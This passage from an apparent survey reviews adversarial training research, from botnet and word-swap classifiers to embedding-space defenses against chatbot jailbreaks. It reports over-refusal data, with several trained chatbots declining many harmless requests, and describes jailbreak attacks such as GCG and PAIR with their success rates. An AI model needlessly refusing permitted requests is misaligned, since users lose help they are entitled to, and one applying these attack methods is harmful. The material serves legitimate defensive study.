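Dyrmishi and colleagues' experiments outside text also suggest that realism is a poor guide to which examples will help. The researchers trained detectors of botnets (networks of hijacked computers) on examples from PGD, an attack that freely changes the recorded features of network traffic. None of these examples obeyed the rules of real traffic, such as the fixed relation between the number of packets and the number of bytes. Yet the trained detectors resisted every realistic attack on all three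 datasets, including one where the realistic attack had always succeeded before this training.

The two botnet attacks exploited the same weakness, the number of bytes sent from one network port. They also changed the data in similar directions, with average cosine similarities of 0.88 to 0.97.

In a malware test, a realistic attack altered actual Windows programs, and the detector correctly identified 76.3% of the altered malware. Training on examples from that attack raised the detection rate to 95.2%. Training on three kinds of unrealistic examples left the rate between 75.4% and 76.8%, and using four times as many did not help. One kind obeyed all the known rules for the file features but did no better than the other two, which mostly broke them. All three kinds moved the data in a different direction from the realistic attack, with a cosine similarity of 0.39.

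The botnet and malware experiments differed in their models and training as well as their examples. The botnet detector was a neural network trained on fresh examples throughout. The malware detector was a random forest, a collection of decision trees, which Dyrmishi and colleagues retrained once. PGD can't attack a random forest directly, so they generated its examples against a separate neural network. That mismatch between models could explain some of the failure.

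### Training on deliberately dissimilar words

If matching the attack is what counts, a trainer might do well to imitate an attack's bad habits. Hauser and colleagues did this for word-level attacks, which tend to choose replacements that are not very similar to the original word. In each training text, they replaced up to 40% of the words, choosing those that mattered most to the model. The candidates *v* for a word *w* were all words with an embedding similarity above 0.5, and the less similar a candidate was, the more likely they were to pick it:

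$$p(v) = \frac{1 - \cos(w, v)}{\sum_{u} \left(1 - \cos(w, u)\right)}$$

A candidate with a similarity of 0.5 is thus five times as likely to appear as one with a similarity of 0.9. The method deliberately produces examples that are bad by the field's usual standards, with many changed words and low similarity. Hauser and colleagues called it debatable whether these examples were still valid inputs. They compared the method with adding TextFooler's examples once and with generating new examples from a different attack throughout training.

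| Training | News: TextFooler's success | News: clean accuracy | News: hours | Yelp: TextFooler's success | Yelp: clean accuracy | Yelp: hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 85.0% | 94.6% | 0.3 | 90.5% | 97.3% | 0.5 |
| Dissimilar words | 52.4% | 94.8% | 5.6 | 29.8% | 97.1% | 9.1 |
| TextFooler's examples, added once | 56.2% | 94.3% | 45.2 | 95.1% | 96.7% | 56.9 |
| Fresh adversarial examples | 34.5% | 92.8% | 160.3 | 59.5% | 95.9% | 107.9 |

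Training on the dissimilar words protected BERT better than training on TextFooler's examples did on both datasets. It also took a fraction of the time and barely reduced clean accuracy. Newly generated adversarial examples did best on news items. They did worse on Yelp, but Hauser and colleagues stopped that training early because of the computation it required.

Adding TextFooler's examples to the training data did not help on Yelp reviews. Hauser and colleagues thought this was because the reviews are easier to attack, so TextFooler needed fewer changes and its examples made weaker training data. On average, TextFooler changed 16% of the words in the Yelp examples and 24% in the news examples. But Hauser and colleagues didn't test their explanation by varying the perturbation rate within one dataset.

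Rare words probably explain much of the benefit. In the news items, the typical word that TextFooler replaced appeared 736 times in the training data, while the typical replacement appeared only 18 times. In the Yelp reviews, the figures were 4,240 and 19. A model learns little about how a word relates to the label if the word hardly ever appears in its training data. Random replacement adds more examples of such words, and for that purpose the new sentence doesn't have to be a good paraphrase.

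Some of the apparent protection may also come from models ignoring words that matter, since people in Herel and colleagues' study accepted only 8% of TextFooler's successful attacks on Yelp reviews.

Hauser and colleagues added a second step that runs when the model is in use. It makes eight copies of each incoming text, randomly replaces 40% of the words in each (leaving out common words such as "the"), and adds up the model's scores for the eight copies. This cut TextFooler's success rate to about 4% on both datasets and lowered clean accuracy by a percentage point or less. But the attacks had targeted the model without this step. An attacker who can query the whole system would search for texts that still fool the model after the random replacements, and Hauser and colleagues left testing such attacks for later work.

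In *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training*, Ivgi and Berant (2021) drew all their training examples from the same pool of permitted synonym swaps and varied how they chose among them. They filtered synonyms more strictly than TextFooler does and ran a user study to check that the swaps preserved the labels. They tested short and long film reviews and yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages.

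Adding four to eight random versions of each text protected the models at least as well as adding adversarial examples once, and made training about ten times faster. When Ivgi and Berant instead searched for new adversarial examples at every training step, the models became substantially more robust on all three datasets.

Searching for texts that fool an old version of the model may be little better than choosing texts at random, even when the labels are mostly right. The weak results in Morris and colleagues' experiment may be due more to generating the examples only once than to their quality. Examples that meet strict quality standards might do better if the trainer kept generating new ones, but the experiment didn't test that.

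### Robustness that disappears on inspection

These comparisons depend on measuring robustness correctly, and a common way of measuring it can be badly wrong. Most word-level attacks try out changes to a text and keep those that reduce the model's confidence in its answer. If the confidence hardly moves, the search has little to guide it and may fail even though texts that would fool the model exist.

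Raina and colleagues demonstrated this by altering a trained model's confidence without altering any of its answers. A classifier gives each label *c* a score, and a standard formula turns the scores *l* into probabilities. Dividing the scores by a number *T*, called the temperature, changes how extreme the probabilities are:

$$p(c) = \frac{\exp(l_c / T)}{\sum_i \exp(l_i / T)}$$

The label with the highest score stays the same for every *T*, but a very small *T* makes the model nearly 100% confident in every prediction. Such a model is miscalibrated, meaning its confidence doesn't reflect how often it is right. To see whether a gain in robustness was real, Raina and colleagues restored sensible confidence levels, searched for adversarial examples again, and tested those examples on the original model.

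The table shows DeBERTa's accuracy on short film reviews when attacked with TextFooler. A training step that rescales the gradients unintentionally made the last two models overconfident.

| Model | Accuracy under attack, measured as usual | After correcting the confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 17.8% | not needed |
| Same model, confidence pushed towards 100% | 54.4% | 17.8% |
| Ordinary training with rescaled gradients | 47.2% | 18.8% |
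| An adversarial training method with rescaled gradients | 56.5% | 18.4% |

The false gains of about 30 to 40 points are larger than almost any difference between training sets described above, so a researcher could easily attribute them to better adversarial examples.

This happens only when confidence is extreme. Two other adversarial training methods that Raina and colleagues tested left confidence close to normal, and the gains from typo training remained after the correction. Nothing in particular suggests that Yoo and Qi or Hauser and colleagues measured an illusion, but both used attacks that rely on confidence scores, and neither reported this check, which came years later.

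The comparison in *TaeBench* is safe from miscalibration because it uses a fixed set of adversarial texts, so nobody has to search for new ones against the trained model. But fixed sets usually make a model look more robust than it is. Yoo and Qi's near-synonym model correctly classified 94% of the TextFooler examples from long film reviews that had fooled normal BERT. When they ran TextFooler again on this model, the attack succeeded 66% of the time. DistilBERT would probably miss far more than 14.6% of toxic texts if an attacker searched for its new weak points.

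Raina and colleagues also increased robustness without any adversarial examples by training DeBERTa at a very high temperature, which pushes the model's scores for different labels further apart. After correcting for confidence, this raised accuracy under TextFooler from 18.8% to 26.8% and under PWWS from 21.4% to 31.5%. Adding DeepWordBug's examples to the training data instead gave 22.4% and 26.1%. An ordinary training setting can therefore matter as much as the choice of adversarial examples, so a fair test of example quality has to keep such settings the same.

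### Do larger models change the picture?

None of these experiments trained a large language model as the filter, but Zhu and colleagues did test two filters built on such models. Llama Guard, from Meta, missed 77% of the toxic adversarial texts based on Wikipedia comments and raised false alarms on 3% of the harmless ones. NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit they ran with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, missed only 9% but raised false alarms on 60%. Both are old by 2026 standards, and neither had been trained on these examples. The results show why a study of training quality needs harmless adversarial texts as well as toxic ones, because a filter can have a low miss rate just by flagging almost any odd text.

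Tamber and colleagues' 2026 results for search and reward models fit the pattern that training helps most against attacks similar to the training examples. Training on crude edits helped much more against a crude attack than against fluent word swaps.

*Heuristic Quality Assessment of Textual Adversarial Examples*, which Rizzo, Lo Cascio and colleagues presented at a conference in February 2026, describes a way to score the quality of adversarial texts with little computation. Its stated aim is to make the attacked models more resilient. The method combines five measures of similarity and information content and rejects texts that fall too far short of a perfect score. The researchers tested it with BERT, RoBERTa and an older type of neural network, but they did not train any of these models on the resulting examples. They measured how often detectors caught the adversarial texts, and the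 benefit they demonstrated was to the attacker. With the quality check, a perplexity detector caught 32% of the texts instead of 37%, and a detector that looks for unusual sentence embeddings caught 40% instead of 47%.

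## Can changes that are not readable text make a model more robust?

All the training examples in the last section were text, even the misspelled and nonsensical ones. Some forms of adversarial training leave the text unchanged and alter the numbers that a model computes from it. The altered numbers aren't readable, so if this training protects a model against real textual attacks, good training examples don't have to be readable.

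### Altering the numbers behind the words

A language model starts by looking up an embedding for each word or piece of a word. In *FreeLB*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019) trained models on altered embeddings.

1. Look up the embeddings *X* of a training text.
2. Add small random numbers, δ, to them.
3. Compute the gradient *g*, the direction of change in δ that raises the model's loss fastest, and take a step of length α in that direction.
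4. If δ is now longer than a fixed limit ε, shrink it to length ε.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 a few times, then adjust the model to give the original label to the altered embeddings *X* + δ.

Steps 3 and 4 together are

$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi_{\|\delta\| \leq \epsilon}\left(\delta_t + \alpha \frac{g(\delta_t)}{\|g(\delta_t)\|}\right)$$

where Π stands for the shrinking. This is the usual contest of adversarial training, except that the search runs over vectors instead of altered texts. FreeLB also trains on the versions from every step, not just the last, which costs almost nothing extra because the same computation supplies the gradients for the model's parameters.

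In an invented example, an embedding has only two numbers and "good" sits at (0.4, 0.2). The model gives a word at (*a*, *b*) the score 3*a* + 4*b* − 1 and classifies it as positive if the score is above zero. "Good" scores 1, which means a 73% probability of "positive". The loss rises fastest in the direction (−0.6, −0.8). With α = 0.2, ε = 0.3 and a start at zero, the first update gives δ = (−0.12, −0.16). The second gives (−0.24, −0.32), whose length is 0.4, so step 4 shrinks it to (−0.18, −0.24). The altered point, (0.22, −0.04), scores −0.5, and the probability of "positive" falls to 38%.

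An ordinary training step on "good" would raise both of the model's weights, the 3 and the 4. A step on the altered point, (0.22, −0.04), raises the 3 and slightly lowers the 4, so the model relies less on the number that the attack changed most. The effect is the same whether or not a word corresponds to that point.

FreeLB was designed to improve accuracy on ordinary text, not to defend against attacks, and it raised BERT's score on GLUE, a collection of language tasks, from 78.3 to 79.4. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues avoided real adversarial text because they saw no clear way to swap words and keep the label correct without asking people to check. Instead, they kept δ small "to preserve the semantics", so the limit ε serves the same purpose as a similarity threshold for text.

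### A ball or a set of synonyms

It also has the same weakness, which we can see by adding three words to the example: "great" at (0.7, 0.3), "fine" at (0.2, 0.2) and "bad" at (0.25, 0). "Great" is 0.32 away from "good", just outside the limit, while "bad" is 0.25 away, inside it. The model could then learn to classify the embedding of "bad" as positive. Reducing ε to 0.2 would exclude "bad", but it would also limit training to smaller changes.

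Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, replaced the ball with a region built from synonyms. Their method, ASCC, allows any weighted average of the embeddings of a word's listed substitutes (the word itself included):

$$\hat{v} = \sum_j w_j\, v(s_j), \qquad w_j \geq 0, \quad \sum_j w_j = 1$$

This region is called the convex hull of the substitutes. For "good", "great" and "fine", the hull is a thin triangle that excludes "bad". Most points in the triangle aren't words, so a penalty also pushes the search towards a single substitute.

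On long film reviews, an LSTM (an older type of neural network) had an accuracy of 1.0% under GeneticAttack after normal training, 20.1% after training within a ball and 79.0% after ASCC. With a different network, the penalty raised accuracy under PWWS from 61.6% to 75.7%. A stronger penalty raised that to 78.3% but lowered accuracy under GeneticAttack. Dong and colleagues attribute the drop to the search no longer finding hard enough examples.

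ASCC raised BERT's accuracy under GeneticAttack from 16.4% to 70.2%, but lowered its accuracy on unaltered reviews from 92.2% to 77.5%.

The test also favored the defender, because the defender and the attacker used the same list of substitutes. In *Searching for an Effective Defender*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) found that a BERT model trained with ASCC classified 39.0% of news items correctly under TextFooler when the defender used the attacker's list, but 28.2% when the defender used a different one. The tight region therefore protects best when the lists match, which is rare in practice because a real defender doesn't know which words an attacker will choose.

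### What happened when the limit was loosened

Li, Xu and colleagues compared their new defense with ten existing ones under the same rules. Attackers had to keep sentence similarity at 0.84 or higher and could change at most 30% of the words in a news item or 10% in a long film review. The table shows BERT's accuracy with some of the defenses. The "Adversarial texts" defense adds the attacks' examples to the training data.

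| Training | News: clean | News: TextFooler | News: BERT-Attack | Reviews: clean | Reviews: TextFooler | Reviews: BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 94.5% | 19.1% | 27.2% | 92.1% | 10.3% | 5.8% |
| Adversarial texts | 94.4% | 38.6% | 42.9% | 91.9% | 19.0% | 7.4% |
| ASCC | 92.3% | 28.2% | 32.7% | 87.8% | 19.4% | 11.0% |
| FreeLB | 94.7% | 31.6% | 43.9% | 93.0% | 29.4% | 21.7% |
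| FreeLB++ | 95.1% | 51.5% | 41.8% | 93.2% | 45.3% | 39.9% |

FreeLB++ is the benchmark's own version of FreeLB, which drops step 4 and runs more iterations. It didn't need readable examples to do better than training on real adversarial texts in three of the four tests under attack, and it also slightly improved clean accuracy.

In a separate test on news items, increasing ε from 0.01 to 1 raised FreeLB's accuracy under TextFooler from 30.5% to 45.8%. But accuracy under BERT-Attack fell from 43.6% to 42.5%, and clean accuracy fell from 95.4% to 94.9%.

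It would be easy to conclude from this that the size of the change doesn't matter. But removing step 4 doesn't remove the limit. Each step has length α, so after *t* steps, ignoring the small random start,

$$\|\delta_t\| \leq t\,\alpha$$

The number of steps now limits how much the embeddings can change. Li and colleagues found that FreeLB++ had its highest clean accuracy at 5 steps and its highest accuracy under attack at about 30. Beyond about 30 steps, both got worse. They attribute this to the altered embeddings eventually becoming too unlike the original text. The original limit was therefore too strict, but changes that are too large still do harm.

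An overly strict limit may also explain why one study found the opposite. Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) reported in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models* that training on text made BERT more robust than training on altered embeddings. On long film reviews, four attacks succeeded 63.8% of the time on average after normal training. Two kinds of embedding training raised this to 66.2% and 71.4%, while word-swap training lowered it to between 49.2% and 59.5%. But the embedding training used only three steps and a limit of 0.003, less than a third of the smallest limit in the benchmark's test. The attacks also followed different rules, so the limit is probably not the whole explanation.

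The best result in that study, 41.6%, came from training on reviews that software had translated into another language and back. These are readable paraphrases, and nobody had searched for versions that fool the model. On short film reviews, the same training did about as well as word swaps. Altered embeddings raised clean accuracy from 85.3% to 86.6% on short reviews, while word swaps lowered it. Training with altered embeddings was also much faster. On long reviews, normal training took 79 minutes, compared with 158 with altered embeddings and about 1,500 to 1,600 with fresh word swaps.

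### From classifiers to chatbots

The saving is larger for chatbots, where the aim is to refuse a harmful request however an attacker words it. An earlier method, R2D2, trained a chatbot on the gibberish that the GCG attack adds to requests, and needed 2,570 passes through the model for each example. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) reduced this to 20 passes by altering the embeddings of the harmful request instead.

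Their search looks for the δ that makes a harmful answer most likely. Training then minimizes

$$-\log p(\text{refusal} \mid x + \delta) + \log p(\text{harmful answer} \mid x + \delta) - \log p(\text{good answer} \mid u)$$

where *x* is the harmful request and *u* is an ordinary one. The last term is there to stop the model from refusing everything.

The next table gives results before and after training. In the PAIR attack, a second language model keeps rewriting the request in ordinary language. The conversation score is out of 10. The last column shows how many of 40 plainly harmless requests, such as "Tell me a story", the model answered.

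| Model | GCG success | PAIR success | Conversation score | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 70% → 5% | 27.5% → 15% | 5.8 → 4.6 | 100% → 100% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 25% → 5% | 40% → 40% | 8.1 → 7.4 | 97.5% → 65% |
| Mistral 7B | 87.5% → 17.5% | 90% → 77.5% | 6.7 → 5.8 | 100% → 100% |
| Zephyr 7B | 75% → 5% | 87.5% → 10% | 7.3 → 5.5 | 100% → 99% |
| Zephyr 7B with R2D2 | 0% | 60% | 5.7 | 42.5% |

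(The paper's text gives 40% for PAIR against R2D2, which would not change the comparison.)

Training against adversarial vectors also protected models well against GCG, but protection against PAIR was uneven, and Phi-3 Mini and Mistral gained little or none. A variant of the loss cut PAIR's success rate on Phi-3 Mini to zero, so this training can sometimes protect against rewritten requests. Training on actual gibberish text gave complete protection against GCG but much less against PAIR.

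The gain came from the altered embeddings. When Xhonneux and colleagues ran the variant without them, GCG's success rate fell by only 2.5 percentage points for Gemma and rose by 2.5 points for Phi-3 Mini.

They also varied the size limit and other settings, and the resulting models ranged from very robust but useless to slightly more useful but less robust than normal. According to the main text, larger limits made models more robust and less useful. (An appendix gives the reverse, apparently by mistake.) With no limit, an attack on the embeddings broke every model, including the trained ones. This is unsurprising, since a large enough δ can turn the embeddings of one request into those of any other.

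### Why would vectors protect against text?

Swapping one word for another changes the embeddings, so a model that resists every embedding change of a certain size also resists every swap of that size. This argument doesn't cover GCG, which adds new words instead of altering the existing ones.

Fu and Wang (2026) offer a partial explanation in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*. They studied a simplified language model that receives examples of a numerical rule and must apply the rule to a new number. The attacker alters the last few examples, much as GCG alters the end of a prompt. Fu and Wang proved an upper bound on the trained model's error under this attack, and the bound shrinks as the limit ε used in training grows.

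The bound concerns error under attack and doesn't show what a large ε does to ordinary answers. Their formula for the trained model's predictions does. In the simplest case, with one input of variance 1, an embedding weight fixed at 1 and many examples, it reduces to

$$\text{prediction} = \frac{\text{correct answer}}{1 + \epsilon^2}$$

With ε = 0.5, the model's output is 80% of the correct value, and with ε = 3 it is only 10%. As ε grows, the output approaches zero for every input, which makes the model very hard to manipulate but useless, like a chatbot that refuses every request.

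### Adding readable attacks back in

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) alters the model's activations, the numbers it computes in its inner layers, instead of the embeddings. The method again searches for alterations that push the model towards a harmful answer, and trains the model to give a harmless answer despite them.

Dékány, Balauca and colleagues compared both kinds of vector training with training on text in *MixAT* (2025). Their text examples were paraphrases that use persuasion to get a harmful request answered. They also combined the two approaches by starting the search for δ from a paraphrase instead of the plain request:

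$$S(x) = \{x' + \delta : x' \text{ is a paraphrase of } x,\ \|\delta\| \leq \epsilon\}$$

The table shows results for Zephyr 7B. "Any attack" is the share of 40 harmful requests for which at least one tested attack worked. The last column is the share of harmless requests the model answered, out of 250 from a test designed to provoke needless refusals.

| Training | Paraphrase attack | GCG | Any attack | Harmless requests answered |
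|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 85% | 100% | 98.8% |
| Altered embeddings | 25% | 12.5% | 67.5% | 50.0% |
| Altered activations | 30% | 20% | 52.5% | 38.4% |
| Paraphrases | 2.5% | 55% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| Embeddings and paraphrases, separately | 2.5% | 10% | 22.5% | 47.2% |
| MixAT | 0% | 12.5% | 15% | 74.0% |

Training on altered embeddings protected the model better against gibberish, while training on paraphrases protected it better against paraphrases, much as training on typos works best against typos. Neither method was enough alone. After training on altered embeddings only, an attacker who tried every attack would still have succeeded on two-thirds of the requests.

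Adding text to training also helped against PAIR, an attack none of these models had trained on. PAIR succeeded 55% of the time after training on altered embeddings, 15% after training on paraphrases, and never after MixAT. A paraphrase can change every word and the order of the argument, which puts it far outside a small ball around the original request, so training inside that ball can't reliably prepare a model for it.

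These paraphrases are readable, but they aren't "high-quality" by the field's usual standards, because they change far more than a few words. Dékány and colleagues measured how similar the various training examples were to the original request, and the paraphrases with altered embeddings were the least similar.

MixAT was better than using the two kinds separately by only 3 requests out of 40 on Zephyr and 5 out of 40 on Llama 3. Generating new examples during training made a bigger difference. When the researchers instead generated them all in advance, using Llama 3 before its adversarial training, at least one attack succeeded on 52.5% of requests instead of 25%. In *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026) also use altered embeddings and give the hardest examples more weight.

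### The cost in useful answers

MixAT did more damage to other models than to Zephyr, where the damage was fairly mild. Llama 3 answered 98% of the harmless requests before the training and 40% afterwards. The largest model tested, with 32 billion parameters, fell from 98.8% to 47.2%. The damage barely showed in scores on standard knowledge tests such as MMLU, where the largest model went from 81.1% to 80.7%.

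Fu and Wang found that adversarial training with altered embeddings alone made six models' answers much worse. They measured how often a language model preferred each model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model. This rate fell from 91% to 77% for Qwen2.5 and from 91% to 16% for Mistral, while the success rate of GCG attacks on Mistral fell from 75% to 7%. Their remedy, which evens out the scale of the embeddings in different directions, raised Mistral's preference rate to 29% but lowered Llama 3.1's from 46% to 30%.

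Wrong labels may explain some of the refusals. "Tell me how to kill a Linux process" is harmless, but it differs by only one or two words from a request that a chatbot should refuse. If the ball of altered embeddings around the harmful request includes the harmless one, training teaches the model to refuse both. None of these studies checked how often that happens, and human judges couldn't check the labels of most altered embeddings because there is no text to read.
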